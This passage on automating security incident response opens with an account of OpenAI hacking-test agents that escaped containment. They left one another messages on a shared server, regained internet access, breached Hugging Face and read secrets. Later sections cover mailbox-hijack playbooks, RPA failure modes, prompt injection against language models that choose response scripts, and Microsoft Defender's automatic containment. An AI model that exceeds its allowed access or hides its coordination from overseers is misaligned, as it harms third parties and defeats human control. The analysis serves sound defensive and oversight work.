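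### OpenAI's decision to let the run continue

The alert at Hugging Face did not page anyone. Two weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report, people at OpenAI had received an alert, investigated it and decided that the test could continue.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required | |
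| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over a shared server, and take it offline | |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
| 11 July | | Agents get data out of a production server |
| 13 July | | Security team cuts off the agents |
| 16 July | | Company discloses the breach |
| 19 July | New alert; staff begin stopping the runs | |
| 20 July | Staff link the agents to the breach | Company learns whose agents they were |

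On 27 June, on-call staff responded to an alert about a sweep of the research network for open connections and traced it to agents in the hacking test. They saw that the agents were using a shared server, meant to supply software packages, to leave one another messages and to get into other parts of the network. The staff advised against stopping the run, and OpenAI's report does not explain why. A likely reason is that the agents were supposed to attack things, so an alert about an attack looked like a sign that the test was working.

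The activity was still unsafe even once its source was known, and wrongly letting the test run would be a far worse mistake than pausing it unnecessarily. A pause affects little and can be reversed, since researchers lose some hours and then restart the test. Letting it run left the agents free to keep attacking whatever they could reach, and no later decision could undo what they did.

Stopping the run that day might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI went further on 5 July, when it took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the paths they had used. It resumed the tests two days later, and within about a day the agents had found another way out. The leaders who oversaw that response did not know about the message board or see its importance, although the on-call staff had identified it on 27 June. After the restart the agents built a new one, which they later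 used to share credentials stolen from Hugging Face. Requiring a leader to approve the restart would have given the decision to someone who lacked the most important fact.

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Under its new rule, when a monitor flags a serious problem, teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false positive. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. The person on call no longer needs to prove danger to stop a test. The rule will interrupt some harmless research. Such interruptions are easy to tolerate in a test but would be much harder to tolerate in a hospital's records system.

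The rule also depends on someone answering the page. On 19 July, before the rule existed, staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert. During the delay, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store. OpenAI is now working on software that would end a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time.

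## Software robots and scripted playbooks: containing a hijacked email account

Hugging Face's analysis agents only read logs. A playbook for a hijacked email account needs no language model, but it changes live systems. It locks a member of staff out, switches off their mail rules and can withdraw messages from colleagues' inboxes.

Intruders want a mailbox because other people trust its address. Someone who controls a real account can find an unpaid invoice, reply in the same thread and ask the customer to pay into a new bank account. Microsoft's guide to compromised mailboxes lists the usual signs of a break-in, such as rules that forward mail to an unknown address or move it to a folder few people open, like RSS Subscriptions.

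### From the alert to the restored account

CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) covers only major incidents at US federal agencies and has no steps for a mailbox. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced a web application that builds a response plan from a database of individual countermeasures. One entry in that database, *Identify and Remove Suspicious Email Forwarding Rules* (2025), refers readers to Microsoft's own instructions for a hijacked Microsoft 365 mailbox. *Åtgärder för att hantera nätfiske i M365*, from Sweden's national response team, CERT-SE, does the same. The furniture wholesaler can therefore follow Microsoft's steps and add CISA's warnings.

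At 18:31 on a Thursday, a credit controller at the wholesaler types their password into a fake login page and approves the sign-in on a phone. The intruder who runs the page now has a signed-in session on the controller's account. At 18:40 Microsoft Entra ID, the login system for the company's email and files, raises an alert about a sign-in from a country where the company has no staff.

The playbook then runs the steps in this table. The times for ending sessions and restoring access come from Microsoft, and the others are estimates for a company of this size.

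| Step | How it runs | Time | Can someone undo it? | Approval step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket | Direct connection | Seconds | Yes | No |
| Gather facts | Direct connection | Under a minute | Nothing to undo | No |
| Score the evidence | Inside the playbook | Instant | Nothing to undo | No |
| Disable the account | Direct connection; RPA robot for the old order system | Seconds; about a minute for the robot | Yes, but email takes 35–40 minutes to return | Only for administrators and accounts that run other systems |
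| End open sessions | Direct connection | Up to 15 minutes for email and files, an hour or more for some other applications | Yes, the user signs in again | No |
| Switch off forwarding rules | Direct connection | Seconds | Yes, but not after deletion | Only before deletion |
| Remove added phones, apps and roles | Direct connection | Minutes | Mostly | Yes |
| Find messages the intruder sent | Direct connection | Minutes | Nothing to undo | No |
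| Withdraw them from colleagues' inboxes | Direct connection | Minutes | Yes, from a recovery folder | Yes |
| Tell the user | A person, by phone | Ten minutes | No | A person does it |
| Restore access | Direct connection | 15 minutes for files, 35–40 for email | Yes, but the intruder may get back in first | Always |

The playbook opens a ticket first so that a run that fails halfway leaves a record. A sample playbook from Microsoft for Sentinel, its SIEM and SOAR product, also starts by opening a ticket, then posts a message in the security team's chat. Someone should still read the ticket before closing it. *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (Bridges, 2022) found that SOAR tools made analysts more efficient and reduced switching between programs, but may have made tickets less accurate or complete. Analysts also did slightly worse with the tools they preferred, so their preferences may be a poor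 guide to choosing a SOAR product.

The playbook retrieves the IP address, location, time and result of each recent sign-in from Entra, then searches the audit log for changes to the account. Microsoft advises starting the search just before the suspicious activity and not filtering by event type at first. In the credit controller's case, the log shows that a new phone was registered for sign-in approvals at 18:33. A rule created at 18:36 forwards every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside email address.

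The playbook gives points for each suspicious finding. Suppose a sign-in from an unfamiliar country is worth 30 points, a new phone 30 and a new rule that forwards mail outside the company 40, and the playbook blocks access at 70. A credit controller who buys a phone while on holiday abroad scores 60 and keeps access. The hijacked account has all three signs and scores 100, so it is blocked. This threshold slows the response a little, because the playbook must find more than one sign before it blocks anyone.

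### Locking the account

Microsoft strongly recommends disabling the account until the investigation is over, and considers a password reset the second-best option. A reset doesn't cancel app passwords, the separate passwords that some older mail programs use, and the new password must reach the user by some route other than the mailbox the intruder is reading.

Disabling the account does not immediately remove someone who is already inside. When a person signs in, Entra issues an access token, which gives access to a service such as email for an hour by default. It also issues a refresh token, which the mail program exchanges for the next access token without asking for a password. CISA's *Block and Reissue Tokens* (2025) points out that a thief who has the tokens needs neither the password nor the phone. So after disabling the account, the playbook also revokes the refresh tokens. If it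 revoked them first, an intruder who knows the password could sign in again and get new ones before the account was disabled.

How long the intruder then keeps access depends on the application. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) treats access tokens as impossible to revoke, which would leave the intruder up to an hour. Microsoft's email, Teams and SharePoint services can cut off access sooner, because Entra notifies them of a revocation and they then refuse unexpired tokens. Microsoft aims for this to be almost immediate but warns that it can take 15 minutes, and it does not work for guest accounts. Many other web applications open their own session after the first login, and Entra cannot end those sessions. If the playbook disables the credit controller's account at 18:41, the intruder may be able to read mail until 18:56 and use some other application for longer.

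The wholesaler's order system is one of these. It predates the company's move to Microsoft 365, keeps its own list of users and has no interface for other programs. Microsoft advises companies to identify such applications in advance and have a procedure for them. At the wholesaler, an RPA robot suspends the credit controller's account through the order system's administration page.

Microsoft's sample playbook requires approval before it locks an account. It emails the details to two senior administrators with two buttons, Block and Ignore. Block disables the user and blocks the intruder's address at the firewall, while Ignore closes both the incident and the ticket. The intruder keeps access to the mailbox until one of the administrators responds. The intruder can also press Ignore if the hijacked mailbox belongs to one of them. The playbook *Identity Protection response from Teams* posts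 a similar question in a chat channel, where other analysts can see both the question and the answer.

For ordinary staff, the wholesaler could reasonably skip this approval, because a mistake affects only one person and the account can be restored. However, Microsoft says that SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise a re-enabled account, and email takes 35 to 40 minutes, so a credit controller suspended by mistake would typically be without email for more than half an hour even if someone noticed immediately. The playbook should also require approval before it suspends, say, a fifth account in an hour, since one faulty rule can lock out a whole workforce.

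For administrators' accounts and accounts that run the payroll, the wholesaler keeps the approval step and adds a time limit. If the first person does not answer within five minutes, the playbook calls the next. Euvic's *Automated incident response in Microsoft Sentinel* describes a system the company built for an energy client with 120 users and about 225 incidents a month. Euvic designed it around the suspected compromise of a privileged account because, at an energy company, a mistake in the first minutes can disrupt operations as well as IT.

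### Rules, messages and the way back

A forwarding rule keeps working after the attacker loses access to the account. In an example from CERT NZ's *Mitigating the impact of incidents in M365*, the attacker still receives every email sent to the user. The playbook has to check three places: the mailbox's forwarding setting, the user's inbox rules and the company-wide mail-flow rules. Inbox rules can be hidden from Outlook, so the playbook must explicitly include hidden rules in its search.

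CISA advises administrators to note the forwarding address and disable the rule while they investigate, and to remove it only later. Some forwarding rules are genuine, and removing one can disrupt the business, for example if the sales team relies on it to copy orders to a haulage firm. The playbook can therefore switch off any rule created since the suspicious sign-in that forwards mail outside the company, and leave older ones for an analyst. It should then search every other mailbox for the same forwarding address, because the credit controller may not be the only victim.

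Microsoft's guide also covers phones for approving sign-ins, applications with access to the account and administrative roles that an intruder may have added. An analyst decides what to do about these, because the playbook can detect that someone registered a phone at 18:33 but not who has it.

The search finds eleven sent messages. Three went to colleagues and eight to customers, with new bank details. Microsoft's tools can withdraw the first three by "soft deletion", which removes a message from the inbox but lets an administrator recover it. Pen Test Partners, a security testing firm, lists this among the actions that Microsoft's email protection can automate. The wholesaler cannot withdraw the eight messages sent to customers. CERT-SE tells organisations to inform both internal and external recipients. Someone at the wholesaler should phone the eight customers that evening, because they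 have just had one false email from the company and have good reason to doubt another.

Someone must also phone the credit controller, using the number in the personnel file, because intruders sometimes change the contact details in the staff directory. Microsoft lists such changes as a symptom of a hijacked account. An intruder can also ring the helpdesk and pose as the locked-out user. CISA's *Reset User Account Passwords* (2025) advises deciding in advance how staff will verify anyone who asks for a manual reset.

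On Friday at 08:10 an analyst sets a new password and re-enables the account, and email works again by about 08:50. If the intruder sent a great deal of mail, Microsoft may also have blocked the mailbox from sending, and an administrator has to lift that block separately. Restoring the account needs an approval step more than suspending it did, because a premature restoration can return the mailbox to the intruder after the company has stopped looking, whereas the credit controller gets email back in less than an hour once someone spots a wrong suspension. CISA warns that malware on the user's device, or an automated workflow the intruder left behind, can recreate the forwarding rule after someone deletes it. The playbook therefore checks the rules again the next day before the incident lead closes the ticket.

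### How a robot on a screen goes wrong

Rackspace's *How to remediate a compromised user account and mailbox in Office 365* gives many of the same steps as a series of clicks. An RPA robot could follow them almost word for word, but a small change in the interface could make it do harm. Rackspace has the administrator tick a box marked "Block this user from signing in", whereas Microsoft (2026) has the administrator clear a box marked "Account enabled". A robot that ticks whatever box it finds would lock the account on the first page and leave it open on the second. Rackspace also tells the administrator to untick "Send password in email". If a redesign moves that box and the robot misses it, the new password goes out by email, which Rackspace warns could let the attacker back into the account.

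After a robot suspends an account by clicking through a web page, it should check that the suspension worked, because a "changes saved" message is weak evidence. The robot can reload the user's page and read the status. A better check is to have another program try to sign in with a test account that the robot has just suspended the same way. Where a direct connection exists, the company should use it instead of having the robot work through the screen. Microsoft now gives point-and-click instructions for a single user and recommends scripts for any response that a team will repeat or apply to many people.

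Robots also fail for more ordinary reasons. ISG's *A Troubleshooting Guide to a Web Application-based Automation* has the investigator check whether the application is down, whether someone has changed the robot's password and whether a button is missing. Any of these can stop a robot partway through its work. Suppose the wholesaler's robot suspends the credit controller in the order system, but its browser crashes before the robot ends the open session. If the ticket records only that the robot ran, the analyst will assume the intruder is out. The robot should verify each step and then record it in the ticket, and a restarted run should begin at the first step with no entry. The most protective step should come first, so that a run that fails early still leaves the account locked.

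A restarted run, or a second alert about the same sign-in, can cause the script to repeat a step. Setting an account to "disabled" twice is harmless, but a second password reset cancels the password that the analyst has just read out to the credit controller over the phone. A second pass over the forwarding rules may overwrite the saved copy of the original rules with one in which every rule is already off. The script should therefore set each item to a specific state, such as "disabled", and never toggle it. It should also check the current state before acting and refuse to start a second run on a ticket that already has one.

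Each robot should have its own login, with the weakest role that does its job. Sharing one powerful login would be easier, and CISA's entry on refresh tokens says administrators will in most cases need Global Administrator rights, the highest level in Microsoft 365, to revoke tokens for every kind of user. But a thief who stole a shared login with those rights would control all the company's accounts, and nobody could tell from the logs which robot did what. Under Microsoft's guidance, a User Administrator can disable ordinary users, and only administrators' accounts require a stronger role. The robot that suspends credit controllers should therefore be unable to suspend an administrator.

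The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, shows how these controls lapse. In December 2022 it had 119 active robots doing routine office tasks. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), the agency's policy required automatic monitoring of every robot, weekly reviews of its logs and a full review each year. The agency never set up the monitoring or did the annual reviews, and the staff who ran the robots could not review the logs because they had not been given access. When the auditors asked about this, the programme's managers deleted the requirements. The agency had also retired 24 robots, but it missed its own 14-day deadline for removing access for 55 of the 56 people who had run them. Two people kept their access to a robot that handled social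 security numbers for more than four months after it was retired, and seven kept access to another that handled similar personal data for almost ten months.

GSA agreed with the recommendations but objected to the auditors' warning that a robot could wrongly delete thousands of records before anyone noticed. It said its controls made that technically impossible. The auditors, who had found weak supervision but no such deletions at GSA, replied that the warning described a general risk of RPA. HUD Office of Inspector General's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* similarly recommends that the US housing department keep central logs of what its robots do and regularly review who has access.

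Eventually a case will fall outside the script. The wholesaler's directors might have accounts that the company manages on its own servers and copies to Entra. For those, Microsoft recommends also disabling the account on the company's servers and resetting the password there twice. A script written for the other accounts won't include those steps, so it should stop, leave things as they are and page a person. The page has to wake somebody, which the alert at Hugging Face failed to do. *Five Reasons Why You Should Audit RPA*, published by the robot vendor Automation Anywhere, also recommends "circuit breakers" that halt a robot when it malfunctions, and a plan for carrying on without it.

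### What robots have saved

Most figures on RPA come from the companies that sell it. UiPath's *Use Cases of RPA Facilitating IT Process Transformation* describes a robot that creates accounts for new staff. It handles more than 1,000 requests a month, at 15 minutes each, and UiPath estimates that it saves over 200 hours. The design is sensible, since exceptions go to a service desk and staff confirm that each account works before closing the case. However, UiPath seems to have calculated the saving by multiplying requests by minutes, and auditors have found that such estimates can be badly wrong.

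The housing department claimed that 14 robots saved 13,644 hours of work a year. Its inspector general found seven robots that saved 1,015 hours, Federal Times reports. GSA claimed that its robots saved more than 240,000 hours a year. Its inspector general called that figure inaccurate and unreliable because nobody had asked the robots' users how much time they saved. A later review by the inspector general found that GSA had corrected the problems behind the claim.

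A more modest and more believable figure comes from the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US military. During the Covid-19 pandemic, its IT directorate had a robot prepare the daily report on which employees were on site and which were unaccounted for. The robot saved 40 minutes a day, or 173 hours a year. The annual figure is again the daily one multiplied over the working year, but one team could check the 40 minutes against its own experience. The robot only compiled a report, so the figure is weak evidence about security work. Hours saved would also be the wrong measure for a hijacked mailbox, where a robot is worth having if it reliably locks the order system at 18:42 on a Thursday, when nobody is at a desk.

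### A model selects, a script executes

A script that stops at every unforeseen case will page people often. To reduce these interruptions, several security products of 2026 put a language model in front of the scripts. The model reads the alert, investigates and chooses an action, which ordinary code then carries out. In the credit controller's case, the model would return the name of a script, "disable account", and the account to run it on. The script would check that the account exists, that it is not on a protected list and that the company has not reached its hourly limit, and then send the command.

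This division has an advantage over an agent that writes its own commands, because people have tested each script and the model cannot invent a new one. It also limits what an intruder can do through the model. The mailbox under investigation contains text the intruder wrote, some of which could be instructions aimed at the model. With a fixed list of actions, the worst those instructions can cause is a listed action on the wrong account. That can still do harm, because the script would run just as reliably if the model chose the finance director's account instead of the credit controller's.

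Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* describes a product close to this pattern. Its model chooses each next step based on what the investigation has found and runs blocks of actions that the customer's team has built and validated. The customer decides where the model may act alone and where it must wait for approval. SentinelOne says SOAR playbooks break when events don't follow the script, which is a fair criticism, though the company sells a replacement. It also says the model carries out more than 8,500 critical investigations a day. The workflow features that link those investigations to actions were not yet generally available when SentinelOne announced the product.

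Help Net Security's *Critical Start expands MDR capabilities with multi-agent AI system* describes ten AI agents used by Critical Start, which monitors customers' systems for a fee. One agent writes fixed scripts and runs them through an automation layer, and a person authorises the sensitive actions. This only partly removes the risk of the AI drifting from its plan, although the company says it removes it entirely. A fixed script does the same thing every time, but nobody has yet seen a newly written one do the right thing. A customer should ask who tests a new script before its first real use. Critical Start says an analyst's investigation takes ten minutes, while the model produces its output in seconds.

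Blackpoint Cyber's product most resembles the wholesaler's playbook. It contains hijacked Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts without waiting for a person when its confidence in the threat is high, according to Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks*. Blackpoint trained it on years of its analysts' decisions and says that people set its limits. The company reports containment times of under two minutes on average and 21 seconds at best.

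Those figures probably measure the time until the command goes out, though the announcement doesn't define them. If so, an intruder in Microsoft email may keep reading for up to 15 minutes afterward, and cutting the decision from two minutes to 21 seconds would shorten a 17-minute exposure by only about a tenth. The large gain comes from not waiting for an administrator who is away, and a scripted playbook already provides that. A model is worth adding if it judges unclear cases better than a points score does. To judge that, a buyer would need to know how many genuine users the software has locked out by mistake, which none of the three companies reports in its announcement.

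## Containing ransomware without waiting for approval: Microsoft Defender

Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender security products, contains attacks without waiting for human approval. Microsoft puts its confidence in these containment actions at 99% or higher, and the customer's security team can undo any of them afterwards.

Attack disruption is aimed mainly at ransomware, malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. In the worst attacks, attackers work through the network by hand for hours or days, collect powerful accounts and then encrypt as many machines as they can at once. The encryption can take only minutes, so the files may be encrypted before anyone has read a request for approval. Microsoft introduced attack disruption in November 2022. In October 2023 it made the feature available, on by default,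 to customers who have only the Defender program on their computers.

### From separate signals to a containment

Defender first links related signals from computers, login systems, email and cloud applications into a single incident. An attack on a medical research laboratory in August 2023, which Microsoft described that autumn, shows why this helps. At about four on a Friday morning, someone reset the password of the laboratory's default domain administrator account, which can control every computer on its Windows network. Nobody had used the account on a monitored machine for months, but minutes after the reset the intruders were using it to scan the network for shared folders. They also opened a remote session on a database server, tried to tamper with its security software and ran tools that steal passwords.

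Password resets are routine and administrators sometimes scan networks, but the combination, from a dormant account before dawn, pointed to an intruder. Defender marked the account as compromised and blocked it on the laboratory's monitored machines.

Microsoft calls that decision incrimination, and it can also apply to a computer or a network address. It works like the points score in the wholesaler's playbook for hijacked mailboxes, except that Microsoft builds the detectors and the customer doesn't see the score. The detectors use several kinds of machine learning, including models of how accounts and machines connect and some small language models trained for the purpose. Defender then applies one or more actions from a fixed list.

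| Action | What happens | Where it applies | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain a user | Machines running Defender refuse the account's network logins and file access, and end its remote sessions | Workstations and servers | Automatically within five days, or earlier by hand |
| Disable a user | The company's directory switches the account off | Wherever the account works | Someone enables it again |
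| Contain a device | Other machines running Defender refuse traffic to and from it | Workstations and servers, but only partly on domain controllers and similar machines | Someone releases it |
| Contain an address (preview) | The same, for a device that Defender does not manage | Unmanaged devices | Someone undoes it |
| Isolate a device (preview) | The device itself blocks nearly all traffic except Defender's | Workstations only | Automatically after a set time, or earlier by hand |

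The difference between containing a user and disabling one matters when an intruder has reached a domain controller, the server that stores a Windows network's accounts and checks its logins. Whoever controls that server can re-enable a disabled account. Containment doesn't rely on the server's account directory, because Defender sends the instruction to every monitored machine and each one refuses the account itself.

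Domain controllers are hard to contain because cutting one off completely could stop staff logging in anywhere. Yet Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that attackers breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, and that in more than 35% it is the main machine spreading the ransomware. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, Defender blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic on domain controllers and on the servers that hand out network names and addresses, so that they can keep working.

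Full automatic isolation is newer, and Microsoft limits it to workstations. An analyst can isolate a Windows server by hand, but should first check what runs on it. If the server hosts virtual machines on Microsoft's Hyper-V software, isolating it cuts off all of them.

trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) explains what isolation adds. When Defender contains a device, its neighbours do the blocking, so the action does nothing for a hijacked laptop in a café with no monitored machines nearby. Isolation works there because the laptop blocks its own traffic. It needs Defender on the laptop, however, and the laptop has to be online. If it is not, Defender keeps trying for up to three days and then gives up.

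### An attacker who came back on day five

Microsoft (2026) described a ransomware attack on a large educational institution with more than 2,000 monitored devices, 33 servers and 11 domain controllers. The attacker worked from a computer that Defender did not monitor and already held one domain administrator account. Microsoft could not establish how the attacker had obtained the account.

On the first day, the attacker mapped the network and tried to guess passwords, which raised alerts, but Defender contained nothing. On the second day, the attacker obtained the credentials of several accounts with higher privileges, created new local accounts as a way back in, and started moving between machines. Defender then contained five accounts, and thousands of login and access attempts failed.

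The attacker still had other privileged accounts and used them on day five, this time through group policy, the Windows mechanism that administrators use to send settings to every computer at once. They created a policy that switched off some of Defender's protections. Defender raised a tampering alert and, in response, temporarily stopped new policies from taking effect on the machines within the attacker's reach. This feature, which Microsoft calls predictive shielding, kept the first policy off about 85% of devices.

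About ten minutes later the attacker created a second policy to make each machine copy the ransomware from a shared folder and run it. No machine encrypted its files this way, because the block was already in place. But the attacker also used several compromised accounts to encrypt files directly over the network, and succeeded with some files before Defender contained more than a dozen further accounts and devices.

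Microsoft says it fully protected roughly 97% of the devices the attacker tried to encrypt. It does not say how many machines lost files, but if the 700 it counts as saved are the 97%, about 20 did.

The block on new policies was a sensible automatic action. It affected many machines but was temporary, and few organisations would suffer if a new setting arrived some hours late. It could have hindered responders, though, since it would presumably also have delayed any policy they sent out to fight the attack.

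The weak part of this success was the response between day two and day five. Defender had signalled on day two that someone held several of the institution's most powerful accounts. Responders could have used the next three days to replace every privileged password and delete the new local accounts, the sort of eradication that Nelson and colleagues recommend. Microsoft's write-up does not mention what the institution's staff did in that time, but the attacker still had enough accounts to try again.

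Attackers in Microsoft's other cases also switched accounts. In June 2023, a criminal group using Akira ransomware attacked an industrial engineering company on a Sunday evening. The group tried to encrypt files about half an hour after its activity began, and Defender blocked the account it was using. Later that day, the group tried again through other accounts, and Defender blocked those too.

At a manufacturer, another group using Akira prepared for this by creating two new domain administrator accounts. Defender contained one of them and the stolen account that had created it, but the group used the other to log in to a domain controller and start encrypting over the network. Defender then contained that account and partly contained the domain controller. Defender has to catch each new account in time, whereas responders can stop the attack by finding and removing all the spare accounts.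 Staff at the medical laboratory completed the removal by ending the intruders' sessions on two servers and disabling the administrator account in the directory.

### How fast it acts, and what 99% measures

The most detailed public timing comes from QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code. Two of Defender's detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. Defender took 102 seconds to connect the alerts and choose isolation, 14 to start it and 12 to complete it, or 128 seconds in total. That is far shorter than CrowdStrike's average breakout time, but still too slow for the fastest intruders.

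The count starts at the first alert, so the intruder may have had more time than that. In Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, but a list of attack techniques in the same post gives the time as about 09:23.

Microsoft reported an average time of three minutes for disrupting ransomware in 2025. For 2023, it reported that attack disruption had saved 91% of the devices that attackers tried to encrypt. Both figures are the company's own, and it cites only "Microsoft internal data" for the second. Attack disruption protects only machines that run Defender or that Defender can shield, so the 91% figure depends on whether Microsoft counted unmonitored devices among those targeted.

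In 2025 Microsoft wrote that Defender intervenes only when it is more than 99.99% confident of an attack, but its 2026 documentation gives a figure of 99% or higher. Microsoft has not explained the difference, and the two figures may measure different things. If both were the share of containments that were justified, the permitted error rate would have risen from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

Microsoft does at least define the 2026 figure as precision, the share of a detector's alarms that turn out to be real attacks. Reaching that precision is much harder than being right about 99% of individual events, as some invented numbers show.

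Suppose the furniture wholesaler's systems record 10,000 suspicious-looking events, of which 10 are attacks. A detector that recognises 99% of attacks and correctly ignores 99% of harmless events would raise, on average, 9.9 alarms for attacks and 99.9 for harmless events. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real. Software that contained something at every alarm would be wrong about ten times for each time it was right, because harmless events so heavily outnumber attacks. For 99% of alarms on the same events to be real, the detector could raise a false alarm for only one harmless event in 100,000.

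Combining signals is the practical way to get there. Suppose a second detector, equally accurate but using unrelated evidence, checks those 110 alarms. It confirms 9.8 of the real ones and about one of the false ones, so 91% of the remaining alarms are real. Adding a third such detector raises that share to 99.9% but misses a few more attacks.

Real signals are less independent. A contractor who moves the wholesaler's servers to new hardware one night will log in at an odd hour, connect to many machines and copy large files, and may set off all three detectors. Each extra signal therefore helps less than in the example.

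Microsoft therefore tries new detectors in audit mode, where they only record the actions they would have taken. It gradually releases those that meet its requirements and has its own experts review the results. This is good practice, and it means the 99% comes from real customers' data, though Microsoft itself decides which alarms count as correct. trackr.live cautions that the figure does not predict the error rate in any particular organisation, whose staff may behave unusually, and that Microsoft has not published an overall false-positive rate. A single company may never see a mistake, but a contractor that looks after 300 companies, with one containment each per year, could expect up to three mistakes a year.

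### When the attacker wants a containment

Independent evidence on attack disruption is thin. In a paper for the SANS Institute, the student Marcio Enriquez built a test network with 18 user accounts and imitated an intruder working through several of them. Defender disabled all 18, including the domain administrator's, and left the network's accounts system unusable. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reported the result and added that Microsoft had no comment on the paper.

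Audit mode would not reveal this weakness, because the accounts were behaving like hijacked ones and each containment was arguably correct. The harm came from containing all 18, but each containment counts as a success when precision is calculated. An intruder would need considerable access to repeat the attack, and a company with thousands of accounts would be harder to lock out than a laboratory with 18. But an intruder who can act through the accounts of the five people who run the network would not need to get the others contained.

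Enriquez also describes a real incident from spring 2025, in which a user typed a password into a fake website. Within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines. The analysts did not know that Defender had done this, so they mistook the restrictions appearing across machines for a spreading attack and escalated to the organisation's security leaders. On Microsoft's forum, an administrator posting as redherring was similarly unsure what had automatically disabled an account, and another user suggested that it was attack disruption.

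The information was probably available. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, the incident page labels each suspended user and contained device, and any email notification of the incident carries an "Attack Disruption" tag. But an analyst under pressure may be looking at another screen. Containing a user on a domain controller also changes a group policy, which could set off the organisation's alarm for policy tampering. The message that pages a responder should therefore state that Defender took the action, list everything it blocked and explain how to undo the action.

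Customers can exempt particular users, groups of devices or network addresses from the software's automatic actions in advance. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how, though the company recommends against doing so. It advises more strongly against switching off the whole feature, which requires a support request. This advice is understandable, since an exempt account is the one an intruder would most like to steal. There is still a good case for exempting at least one emergency administrator account that has a strong login, is not used day to day and triggers an alarm whenever it is used. Without one, a lockout like Enriquez's could leave nobody able to reverse it.

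Customers can choose a "semi" level of automation for a group of devices. Microsoft's descriptions of the semi levels mention approval for some or all repairs, but Microsoft states on another page that attack disruption still runs at the semi level without manual approval. Only "no automated response" exempts the group, and that also turns off automated investigation there. An administrator who picked "semi" for the payment servers to get an approval step would not have one for containment.

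Some actions can also be hard to undo. Lifting a user's containment requires a Global Administrator. Some computers that reach the internet through a web proxy may not recover from isolation, and Microsoft provides a script to release Windows machines that stop responding. The opposite problem is a containment that ends too soon. If the wholesaler has a nightly job that enables every current employee's account, that job could let an intruder back in while the analysts are still investigating.

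### How sure the software should be before it acts

Microsoft applies its 99% standard to containment actions in general. An organisation that sets up its own playbooks can choose a different threshold for each action, based on the harm that a mistake and a delay would each cause.

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm marks a real attack. Let *C* be the cost of containing something when there is no attack, and *L* the harm that acting at once prevents, compared with waiting for a person. If the software acts immediately, it does needless damage with probability 1 − *p*, so the average loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it waits, the average loss is *pL*. Acting at once is better when

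*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, so the software should act at once when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The table applies this to the wholesaler. All the amounts are invented, and the currency makes no difference.

| Situation | *C* | *L* | Act at once if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop, nobody on duty | 500 | 50,000 | 1% |
| Isolate the payment server, nobody on duty | 400,000 | 600,000 | 40% |
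| Isolate a laptop, a person answers within minutes | 500 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Block only some of the payment server's traffic, nobody on duty | 20,000 | 500,000 | 4% |

Isolating a laptop is worthwhile even if 98 alarms in 100 are false, because a false alarm loses only a morning's work on one machine. Wrongly isolating the payment server is more serious because it stops the company taking money.

When somebody can answer within minutes, waiting does less harm, so *L* falls and the threshold rises, in the laptop's case from 1% to 20%. In the earlier example, 9% of the single detector's alarms were real. Because 9% lies between the two thresholds, the software should isolate the laptop by itself at three in the morning but ask the analyst at three in the afternoon. The technology doesn't fix either threshold, and hiring a night shift would raise the overnight one.

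Defender only partially contains domain controllers because a narrower action lowers *C*. If the software can block only the traffic intruders use, it can act on the payment server with much weaker evidence. This assumes the block leaves payments mostly working, which someone should test beforehand.

By the same formula, a 99% threshold is right only if a wrong containment does 99 times as much harm as the delay. That is far too cautious for a laptop. Microsoft's figure is an average over all containments, so Defender may act on some less certain cases. A high standard is still a natural choice for Microsoft, which cannot see how much harm a wrong lockout or a delay would do to each customer and will be blamed for wrong lockouts. But that caution will harm customers, because some real attacks will fall short of the standard and wait for an analyst.

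Microsoft's newest extension of attack disruption, vulnerability shielding, temporarily restricts systems with a known security flaw until the customer installs the repair. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced it in November as a preview. Restrictions applied before an attack need administrators' approval, and the software helps them decide by simulating the effect on 90 days of real activity, according to Clubic's *Microsoft Defender va pouvoir protéger les systèmes vulnérables* (2026). Administrators can take a day to answer at that stage, but during an attack their answer may come too late, and Defender applies restrictions without approval.

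The formula assumes *p* is known, but a security product's confidence score may not be a true probability, and an intruder can raise it deliberately. The formula also treats each containment separately, so it would have approved all 18 lockouts in Enriquez's laboratory, even though disabling one more account does far more harm when few administrators are left. An hourly limit like the one in the wholesaler's mailbox playbook would help, though a real intruder with many stolen accounts would also benefit from the pause in containment.

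*L* should also be reduced, because containment may only slow an intruder who holds other accounts, as it did at the educational institution. The calculation also assumes that the person who answers will judge correctly. A hospital can't compare a delayed operation with the price of a laptop without debating what the delay is worth, and its managers and doctors should do that before an attack.

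## Protective actions that caused outages: Microsoft Entra and Cloudflare, 2025

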